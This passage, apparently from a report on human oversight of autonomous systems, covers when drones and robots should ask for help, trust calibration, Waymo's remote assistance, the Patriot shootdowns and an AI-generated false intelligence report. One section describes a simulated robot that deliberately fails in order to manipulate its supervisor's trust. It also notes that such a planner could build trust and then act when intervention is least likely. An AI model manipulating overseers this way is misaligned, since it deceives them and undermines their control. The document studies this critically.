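With these numbers, the drone should ask when the chance is between 2.5 and 50 percent. The answer is most useful at about 5 percent, rather than 50, because missing a person is twenty times as bad as a wasted descent. By 50 percent, the drone should go and look without asking. A rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 0.8" ignores the stakes and would make the drone ask at 60 percent, when the question isn't worth asking.

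The calculation also depends on the machine's uncertainty about the supervisor. If there is a 10 percent chance that the shape is a person, a perfect answer saves 2.7 minutes. If the commander correctly identifies 90 percent of people and 90 percent of logs, her answer saves 1.8 minutes, so asking is still worthwhile. At 80 percent, it saves just under the one minute spent waiting for it, so the drone should descend without asking. The drone should also descend without asking if she is always right but so busy that the wait grows to four minutes.

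Few designers could fill in all of these numbers, and for a drowning person, some minutes of delay do more harm than others. The rule still helps show what a designer has assumed. A designer who sets a fixed confidence threshold is in effect assuming that every mistake is equally harmful and that somebody is always free to answer.

### A question with a guaranteed error rate

One influential method avoids pricing mistakes and lets the designer set an acceptable error rate instead. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots whose next action a language model chose. The method, conformal prediction, turns scores that may be badly calibrated into a short list of plausible actions. It works like this for an error rate of 15 percent:

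1. Collect 400 example situations of the kind the robot will meet, and have a person mark the right action in each.
2. For each example, have the language model propose four actions, add "an option not listed here", and score all five so that the scores add up to 1.
3. Subtract the score of the right action from 1. The result is large when the model thought the right action unlikely.
4. Sort the 400 results and take the 341st smallest, because 401 × 0.85 is 340.85. Suppose it is 0.8.
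5. In a new situation, keep every action with a score of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
6. If exactly one action is left, carry it out. Otherwise ask a person.

Suppose a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If the model scores the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both stay on the list and the robot asks which to use. If the user had said "the plastic bowl", the scores might be 0.9 and 0.05, and the robot would go ahead.

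If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its result from step 3 is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the sorted order. The right action is on the list if the result falls in the first 341 places, and the chance of that is 341/401, or just over 85 percent. This guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor. Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter cut-off in case the 400 examples happen to be unrepresentative. For tasks with several steps, they use the lowest score that any correct step received, so that the error rate covers the whole task.

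One test of conformal prediction used a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, some of which it had not been given. The target was 75 percent success. The arm succeeded in 74 percent of 50 trials, compared with 38 percent when it never asked for help, but it asked in 92 percent of the trials and at 58 percent of the steps. A simpler method, which added options until their scores reached a set total, needed help in every trial to achieve the same success rate. Even with conformal prediction, a supervisor of ten such robots would have faced constant requests for help.

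With this method, the supervisor has to answer more questions when the model is weaker. In a kitchen experiment with an 85 percent target, the robot chose an acceptable plan 87 percent of the time with its original model and asked for help in 67 percent of cases. The researchers then swapped in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that favoured certain answer letters whatever the question, and ran the planning without the robot. Plans were still acceptable 87 percent of the time, but the system asked for help in 86 percent of cases. Both models are long out of date, and newer ones should need less help.

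The guarantee's two main assumptions are that new situations come from the same source as the examples and that the person answers correctly. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, so the robot can still fail to pick up the right bowl, or its description of the room can leave the bowl out. In the kitchen, 87 percent of the robot's plans were acceptable, but it completed the task in 76 percent of cases.

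For safety, a designer has to measure the error rate of a robot's unsupervised actions separately, because that rate can exceed 15 percent even when the overall error rate is 15 percent. If the right action is missing from a list of three, the person asked to choose can halt the robot, but if the list holds a single wrong action, the robot carries it out without asking anyone. Both count as the same kind of error under the guarantee. In the kitchen, 13 percent of plans failed and the robot acted alone in 33 percent of cases. If all the failures had been among those cases, 39 percent of its unsupervised actions would have been wrong, though the true figure was probably much lower.

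### What people make of a stated probability

Supervisors can misread even a well-calibrated score when it is put into words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the group, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The supervisor of a drone that reports a "possible person" could misjudge the probability in the same way, and would have less time to clear up the confusion.

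Numbers remove that ambiguity, but people under pressure may stop using them. The four-drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell included a display that highlighted predicted bottlenecks (busy periods). Bottlenecks in the next 5 minutes were very likely to happen, and those 10 to 15 minutes away were much less likely, but the highlighting didn't show the difference. People allowed for it anyway in the calm session, but in the busy session they treated every predicted bottleneck as equally likely, which helps explain their low scores.

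Only three people used that display, so the result is tentative. The experiment also didn't test highlighting that faded as a prediction became less certain, so it can't show whether such a cue would have helped. Still, the contrast between sessions suggests testing any display of uncertainty when its users are busy, because people who knew the probabilities used them while they had time to think.

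Language models add a difficulty because their fluent prose itself sounds confident. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in them. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

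In a summary from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers describes two gaps. The "calibration gap" is the difference between what a model knows and what people think it knows. If a model's scores average 70 percent and readers assume 85, the gap is 15 points. The "discrimination gap" is the difference between how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones and how well the model's own scores can. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the wording of explanations to match the model's internal confidence. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, but the remedy does not depend on their age, because software can choose between "I am sure" and "I am not sure" according to the score. If the scores are inaccurate, the wording will mislead people, so the scores have to be checked against past results first.

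### One power cut, hundreds of questions

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross. The assistant is in the loop for that crossing, because the car waits until it gets an answer. For most of the journey, no assistant is even on the loop. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that assistants answer requests from cars but do not monitor them continuously, and that a car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

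Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the outage produced a "concentrated spike" of requests and a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. According to Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (2026), lights began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

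Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96 percent of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so the total overstates the effect of waiting for an assistant. The delays also affected the emergency services. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed the hotline, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

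The average load that day was not large, at about 11 crossings a minute (seven thousand over eleven hours). If every crossing had led to a one-minute question and the questions had come evenly, about a dozen assistants could have kept up, but the questions came in bunches.

A small model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 800 cars each have a 1 percent chance of needing help in any minute, independently of one another, and each answer takes an assistant one minute. On average, 8 cars ask for help per minute, and more than 20 ask in fewer than one minute in 10,000, so 20 assistants seem like plenty. Then a power cut raises every car's chance to 10 percent at once. In the first minute, 80 cars ask, 20 get an answer, and 60 are left waiting. The last of those will wait three more minutes even if no other car asks. To keep up, the company would need four times as many assistants, who would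 have little to do on any other day.

Such bursts make fan-out estimates unreliable, and each question lengthens the wait for all the others. If the rule for when to ask assumes the usual quick reply, it will keep producing questions even when the wait is several minutes. Stopped cars also create new problems for the cars behind them. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if assistants handle each car separately.

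Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He is right that the cars could generally cross dark junctions, but the rules for when a car requests confirmation are also part of its design. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution during early deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

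The company's remedy deals with both. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a whole region as having no power, which gives every car there the missing context and reduces the number of requests. This is a sensible use of people, because hundreds of cars were unsure partly because of one fact that one person can settle for all of them. Whether a particular junction is clear and how likely another driver is to ignore the four-way stop still differ from car to car.

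Fewer confirmations also mean fewer chances to catch a mistake. How much that matters depends on how often an assistant's answer corrected the car, which outsiders can't tell. Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance, and none disclosed how often assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

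### Cars that did not ask

The power cut overloaded Waymo's assistants with precautionary requests from its cars. In 2026 the company had the opposite problem on freeways, where cars drove into closed construction zones. Assistants who help only when a car requests it offer no protection when the software fails to recognise a hazard.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the report, the defect arose because the software failed to recognise construction zones, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo recalled the driving system on 3,871 cars and updated the software in June.

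Since the update, a car that detects it *may* be in a construction zone slows down without asking anyone. Slowing down does little harm if the guess is wrong, and if it is right, it lengthens the intervention window for the car and for any person who can help. Waymo also enabled more remote assistance for cars that enter such a zone.

These measures did not end the problem. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November 2026. The next day a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless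 taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The company said the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

The November incidents may not have had the same cause as those in the recall. Either way, more assistants would have helped only if something other than the car's own uncertainty had brought them in. For planned roadworks, software could compare each car's position with a list of closures and alert a person even when the car's confidence is high. Waymo's changes after the spring incidents included better identification of planned zones. But a list can miss roadworks that start early or move, and it is unlikely to include a patrol car that begins holding back traffic.

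## How much the supervisor trusts the machine

If a machine doesn't ask for help, its supervisor has to decide when to check it, and she usually checks it less the more she trusts it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A drone commander wouldn't need to trust the drone if she could see every branch herself, and misplaced trust would do no harm if nothing depended on the search.

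Trust is an attitude, reliance is what people do, and trustworthiness is how well the machine deserves to be relied on. The three do not always match. A commander with four drones and a busy radio may rely on a drone she distrusts because she has no time to look at its video. A new firefighter may trust the same drone completely and still check it because the rules require that. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018) cites an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance raised the trust people reported, but their behaviour did not match it. Israelsen and Ahmed therefore advise designers to target behaviour, which is easier to observe than feelings.

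| | The machine is right | The machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The supervisor trusts it and lets it act** | The action goes ahead, and she can attend to something else | A harmful action goes ahead |
| **The supervisor distrusts it and intervenes** | She stops a good action or does the work herself | She prevents the harm |

Researchers call too much reliance "misuse" and too little "disuse". A single bad outcome doesn't prove either. Someone supervising a machine that is right 98 times in 100 will sometimes let an error through, even if she divides her attention sensibly. Misuse means accepting decisions she had reason to question, such as a sighting in heavy rain by a drone that is often wrong in that weather.

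### How trust rises, falls and spreads

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) tracked people's trust in a robot arm one action at a time. In the study, 222 people watched videos of the arm clearing three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm reached for an object, the participant could let it continue or pick up the object instead. The participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

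Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed. The more people trusted the robot, the more trust they lost after a failure and the less they gained from a success. When people intervened, their trust stayed level or fell slightly, so distrust can sustain itself. Someone who always moves the glass themselves never finds out whether the robot would have dropped it. Too much trust lasts until the supervisor notices a failure.

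Early events have a larger effect on trust. In a later experiment by Chen and colleagues, the same success raised trust more if it came near the start. They also cite work by Munjal Desai and others in which early failures lowered trust far more than late ones. A commander whose first flight with a drone goes badly may therefore distrust it long after engineers have fixed the fault.

Trust also spreads from one task to another. In one experiment, people were more willing to let a robot take a wine glass after watching it move bottles, although a sealed bottle is easier to grip and survives a fall. The robot could handle the glass, so the extra trust did no harm. But a drone may follow a moving boat perfectly and still mistake a log for a person, because tracking and recognition can be separate programs. A commander who judges the drone as a whole will trust both programs equally.

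### Why a better machine can let more errors through

In an example with invented numbers, a check takes the commander half a minute and catches 80 percent of the drone's errors, and each uncaught error wastes 25 minutes.

| Errors per 1,000 actions | Average loss if she checks, in minutes | Average loss if she doesn't | Errors that go through if she takes the cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 6 |
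| 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 20 |

The improved drone makes a third fewer errors, but more than three times as many go uncaught, because the commander stops checking once it takes more time than it saves. Her choice is reasonable, since her average loss falls from 0.65 to 0.50 minutes. It becomes a problem if one of the 20 errors kills someone instead of wasting 25 minutes, or if the person who saves time by not checking isn't the person who suffers from the error.

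The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Engineers tend to fix the failures that people notice and report, which leaves the ones that look like normal operation. Once the software stops mistaking logs in open water for people, its remaining errors will mostly involve half-hidden shapes that the commander can't easily identify either.

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how people divide their attention in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while a program monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When the program's reliability stayed constant, people caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes, they caught about four fifths. When monitoring the gauges was their only task,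 they caught nearly all of them in either case. So people were able to see the faults, but constant reliability led them to focus on their other tasks.

### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

When an automated aid fails, people using it can perform worse than they would without it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. All the students had gauges that were always correct, and some also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. When the aid missed an event, its users responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When it recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. The students were not professionals and faced no real danger, but Anthropic's paid testers showed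 a similar pattern with a modern coding agent, approving most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

Chatbots produce the same effect in reasoning tasks. Defense One (2026) describes experiments at the Wharton business school by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave on what they call "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In the experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. They could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. Participants were 25 percentage points more accurate than people with no chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong.

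By those figures, the chatbot would improve average accuracy if it was right more than 15/(25 + 15) = 37.5 percent of the time. Heavy reliance can therefore improve average accuracy and still be dangerous where one wrong answer does more harm than many right ones do good. Defense One reports that people relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, but following a wrong answer doesn't by itself show that someone knew it was wrong.

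If a supervisor asks a chatbot whether her suspicion is right and it agrees, she may become more confident without learning anything. In a Princeton paper that Defense One also describes, a popular chatbot's default behaviour made people more confident but no closer to the truth, much as if they had seen only evidence that supported their guess.

People also reject machines that are better than they are. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let participants stake a payment on forecasts by either a statistical model or a person. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. Participants could see the model's errors, as a crew can when a drone follows a log, whereas people in the flight simulation had to look for most of the errors. That difference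 may largely explain why some experiments find too much trust and others too little.

### A robot that takes trust into account

Chen and colleagues went on to build trust into the robot's planning. The robot can see which objects remain on the table but not how much the person trusts it, so trust is a hidden state that it has to estimate. Engineers call this kind of planning problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It works as follows:

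1. The robot holds a probability for each trust level from 1 to 7.
2. It reaches for an object, and the person intervenes or lets it continue.
3. It updates the probabilities according to what the person did, and according to how a success, failure or intervention usually changes trust.
4. It chooses the next object to maximise the expected reward over the whole task, including the effect of this move on later interventions.

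The rewards reflect how bad it is to drop each object.

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model also needs to predict what the person will do. If she thinks the robot will succeed with probability *b*, the chance that she lets it continue is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b* × (reward for success) + (1 − *b*) × (reward for failure).

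Her belief *b* rises with trust and can differ between objects. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a wary person thinks the robot has a 50 percent chance of succeeding with each object, and a trusting person thinks it has a 90 percent chance.

| Chance of letting the robot continue | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary person | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| Trusting person | 71% | 80% | 86% |

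These differences let the robot learn about the person's trust from what she does. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to her being wary or trusting. If she lets it take a bottle, the probability that she is trusting rises only to 53 percent, because most wary people would have allowed that too. The probability rises to 75 percent if she lets it take the can, and to 95 percent if she lets it take the glass. The glass is the most informative test, but also the worst object to drop.

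To test the planner, Chen and colleagues compared it with one that ignored trust. The robot never failed in either test. The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and the glass last, while the other went straight for the glass. Among 201 online participants, the trust-aware robot led to 54 percent fewer interventions on the can and 31 percent fewer on the glass. Another 20 people sat at a table with a real robot, ten with each planner. In the trust-aware group, nobody intervened on the can, and the intervention rate on the glass was 71 percent lower than in the other group. Teams with the trust-aware robot earned significantly more reward in both tests.

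The results support moving the easy objects first. They are weaker evidence for the value of estimating each person's trust, because a robot that always moved the bottles first, then the can, then the glass might have done just as well, and the experiment did not test one. The model that used trust also predicted people's choices only slightly better than a simpler model without it, even though it had more adjustable parameters.

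### Should a robot manage its supervisor's trust?

The robot in the experiment never failed, so every intervention was a mistake. A company could use the same method on a robot that drops one glass in three and teach its supervisors not to intervene even when intervention is needed.

The reply is that the planner maximises the team's reward, not trust, and the two goals separate once the robot can fail. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that drops the glass 90 percent of the time. Letting it continue is then worth

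0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−9) = −7.8,

compared with 0 if the person takes over. This planner reached for the glass first, when people were most likely to stop it.

The researchers then allowed the robot to fail on purpose and made the bottles worth less. The robot began with the can. If the person let it continue, it inferred that her trust was too high and deliberately failed with the bottles before reaching for the glass. By then she was more likely to take the glass from it. Over 10,000 simulated runs, with no real people taking part, its average reward was −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a planner that maximised trust.

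So a robot can aim for calibrated trust, but only if its software has an accurate estimate of its failure rate. If the software puts the chance of dropping a glass at zero, the same planner will build trust with the bottles and then reach for the glass when the person is least likely to stop it. The planner also has no penalty for deceiving her. When the robot drops bottles it can handle, it corrects her belief about glasses by giving her a false one about bottles. A display showing how often the robot drops each object would correct the first belief without creating the second. Deliberate failure was worth considering only because Chen's robot arm couldn't communicate in words.

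Later models relax some of these limits. In *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), the person and the robot adjust their beliefs about each other's intentions and abilities, and the paper reports better team performance and higher trust. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) treats trust as a hidden state and combines it with formal rules about what the robot must do while a supervisor watches and may take over.

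### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes a third incident, in which Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that the two shootdowns made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, which is consistent with a total of 11 engagements, two against aircraft and nine against missiles.

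A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot a "substantial success" against missiles. But according to MIT Technology Review, it found that the batteries ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. SpaceNews reports that the task force also found that Patriot's systems for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, that it could not combine its radar data with data from other sensors, and that crews should have had a larger role in choosing targets.

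Automatic operation makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when crews have little time to decide. In 2003, however, there were only nine missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software had wrongly labelled one flight in 10,000 as a missile (an invented rate), it would have produced about four false alarms. Almost a third of its alarms would then have been friendly aircraft, even though it was right about 99.99 percent of flights. Operators could therefore trust a very accurate classifier and still be badly wrong about its alarms.

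The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. According to a US Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

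In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, blames a mixture of human and machine failures. The Army had automated much of the work without deciding what the crew's remaining job was or giving them the training and expertise to do it. A person who only watches a screen and presses a button under time pressure does not become a check on the software just because the procedure calls for one.

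More suspicion alone might not have saved the Tornado. The crew accepted the label on their screen because they trusted it, but rejecting it would have been hard because they had little independent evidence to test it against. They had poor connections to other units and no working identification signal from the aircraft. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the task force wrote that the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" and wondered why nobody had properly fixed it.

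### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in September how the military nearly acted on it, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The table follows their reporting as described in Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and in the long extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

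| Stage | What people did | Check described |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest; it combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo | None |
| Report | The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated | None |
| Preparation | The military planned an interception, sent up aircraft and prepared armed personnel to board | None until just before the operation |
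| Final review | Officials looked into the basis of the report | They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had the cargo wrong |

People did check the basis for the claim, but only when aircraft were already in the air. Until then, they had missed both the error about the cargo and that the claim came from a chatbot. It is unclear from the accounts whether the analyst compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest, or how officials discovered the mistake. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. One of its four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and believed that it "almost started a war".

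Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but it fits the officers who planned the boarding less well. They apparently learned only at the end that AI was involved, so they couldn't have overtrusted it before then. The officers trusted a standard report, which normally implies that an analyst has weighed the sources, but a chatbot can produce a report in that format without anyone weighing them. Combining public and secret material may also have made the chatbot's guess look like something two sources agreed on.

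Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, points out that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the information came from. Schuler adds, citing CNN, that military organisations use different AI systems and procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output. The operation had humans in the loop throughout, since a person had to approve the boarding at every level, but it still came within a short time of going ahead.

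### What helps people trust the right amount

Supervisors need to know how accurate a machine is in each situation, because an average can mislead them. Suppose a drone is right 95 percent of the time in sunshine and 70 percent in rain, and four in five searches take place in sunshine. Its average accuracy is 90 percent. A commander who knows only that figure will check the drone's work too much on sunny days and too little on rainy ones.

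Better information doesn't reliably change decisions, though. Dzindolet's participants said they trusted the system more but didn't rely on it accordingly. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that showing a model's confidence in each case helped people trust it more appropriately but did not improve the decisions they made with it. In the Wharton experiments, wrong advice still lowered accuracy when participants were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback.

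More direct evidence supports letting people experience failures as a remedy. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained a small sample of 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who met wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, although not always enough. Such training can have the same effect on trainees as the bottles Chen's simulated robot dropped, but without deceiving them, because they can be told which failures are staged and which to expect in real work. It would also have addressed the gap that the British inquiry found in the Patriot crew's training.

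Another remedy is to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 people an AI's suggestions for making meals healthier. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking.

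Having people judge before they see the machine's answer suits decisions that leave time for it. The analyst could have written down what the manifest listed before asking the chatbot what it meant, and a second analyst could have done the same without seeing the chatbot's answer. A drone commander with five seconds before the drone reaches the branches does not have time for this, so she has more to gain from practising on the drone's failures beforehand, though there is less evidence for such training.

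## Choosing between safety, speed and other goals

A supervisor can trust a machine the right amount and still object to its plan, because she may care more about speed, or less about damage, than the people who programmed it. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) gives an example. A robot can reach its target through corridor A in 2 minutes with a 0.05 chance of a collision, or through corridor B in 1 minute with a 0.2 chance. The robot takes A, but whether A is the right choice depends on how much delay is acceptable to avoid a collision, which somebody has to decide.

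### Dominated plans and the Pareto front

A quality is a measurable goal such as safety, speed, cost or privacy. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. A planner can discard dominated plans without information about its users' priorities. The remaining plans form the Pareto front. The table adds two invented corridors to Garlan's.

| Corridor | Time, in minutes | Chance of a collision | On the Pareto front? |
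|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.05 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| C | 3 | 0.1 | No, because A is faster and safer |
| D | 1.6 | 0.15 | Yes |

Nobody can rank A, B and D without comparing minutes with collisions. A utility function does this by combining the qualities, with weights, into one score. Here it is simplest to write the score as a cost in minutes,

cost = *t* + *c* × *p*,

where *t* is the time, *p* is the chance of a collision and *c* is the number of minutes a collision is worth. Corridor A costs 2 + 0.05*c* and corridor B costs 1 + 0.2*c*. The two are equal when *c* is 1/0.15, or about 6.7. So a robot that prefers A to B is acting as if a collision were worth more than 6.7 minutes. A supervisor who values it at 5 minutes gets 2.25 for A and 2.00 for B, and would take B.

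The robot and the supervisor use the same facts but different values, so a better map or sensor would not resolve their disagreement. Now suppose that both count a collision as 10 minutes, but she believes the chance of one in corridor B is only 0.1 because someone cleared away the boxes that morning. She again wants B, whose total by her figures is 2.0, lower than A's 2.5, but this time checking the corridor would resolve the disagreement. Her objection sounds the same in both cases. If the software responds to the second one by lowering *c*, the robot will take more risks in every corridor, even though only its map of B was out of date.

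*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (Hayes, 2022) points out that a planner can compute a single best solution if it knows the user's utility function in advance. But the form of the function matters as well as the weights. No value of *c* gives corridor D the lowest weighted sum, because D beats A only if *c* is below 4 and beats B only if *c* is above 12. A planner that only compares weighted sums will therefore never offer D, even though it is the best choice for someone who must arrive within 1.7 minutes and wants the lowest risk that allows it.

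### Showing what another plan would cost

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a way for a robot to explain the trade-off behind its plan. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of a task in which actions have uncertain results. It specifies the situations the robot can be in, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads to each possible next situation, and the penalty for each action. "Markov" means that those chances depend only on the present situation and the action, not on how the robot got there. The solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every situation the robot may meet.

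In their example, a robot crosses a building and can drive at full or half speed. At full speed it may hit obstacles, and some routes pass through private offices. The method has four steps:

1. Find the policy with the lowest weighted cost, and record its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness separately.
2. Pick one quality, such as time, and require a better value than the chosen plan achieves. Plan again under that requirement, keeping the cost of the other qualities as low as possible.
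3. Put the difference into a sentence. For Garlan's corridors, the robot would report that B saves a minute but raises the chance of a collision from 0.05 to 0.2, and that it judged the saving not worth the added risk.
4. Repeat this for each quality. If a quality cannot be improved, report that the plan already has the best possible value.

If the improvement required in step 2 is tiny, the alternative may be almost the same plan, which teaches the supervisor little. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore ask for a noticeable improvement but let the planner fall somewhat short of it. They also exclude plans that choose actions at random. Tossing a coin between A and B would average 1.5 minutes and a 0.125 chance of a collision, better than D on both, but a robot that makes the trip once still follows either A or B. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the explanation counts the places where the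 robot would be somewhat or very intrusive.

To test the method, Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 crowd workers and excluded seven who failed checks on their answers. Each participant received a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel, and was told to treat them as her own preferences. She then judged whether each of three robot plans was the best available at those prices. In half the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities and a better plan existed. All 99 participants saw the robot's route with its time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 of them in the explanation group also saw one to three alternatives and what each would improve and worsen.

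The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with explanations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this does not mean that people were right 3.8 times as often, although the paper's discussion puts it that way. The published regression gives these estimates for a typical participant and question:

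| Chance of a correct judgement | The plan was the best for the participant | A better plan existed |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68% | 44% |
| With explanations | 89% | 75% |

Without explanations, people did worse than chance when the robot's priorities differed from theirs. Garlan reports that they tended to agree with the robot, a form of overreliance that does harm only when those priorities differ. They were just as confident in those scenarios as in the others, so they could not have relied on feeling unsure to notice their mistakes.

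The experiment made comparing plans easier than it would be at work. Participants had exact prices and could use a calculator, so once they saw an alternative they only had to compare two totals. Few supervisors could put a dollar value on a collision. But the explanations did help people discover what else the robot could have done, which is the part they find hard. The explanations do not guarantee that the supervisor sees the plan she would like best, because the method chooses the alternatives partly by the robot's own weights. In 2021 Garlan's group was working on a remedy that lets the user point to a route and ask why the robot did not take it. The planner then computes a plan that includes that route and shows what would change. Both kinds of explanation take time to read, so they are better suited to choosing a route than to deciding whether to swerve.

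### Letting the supervisor change the goals

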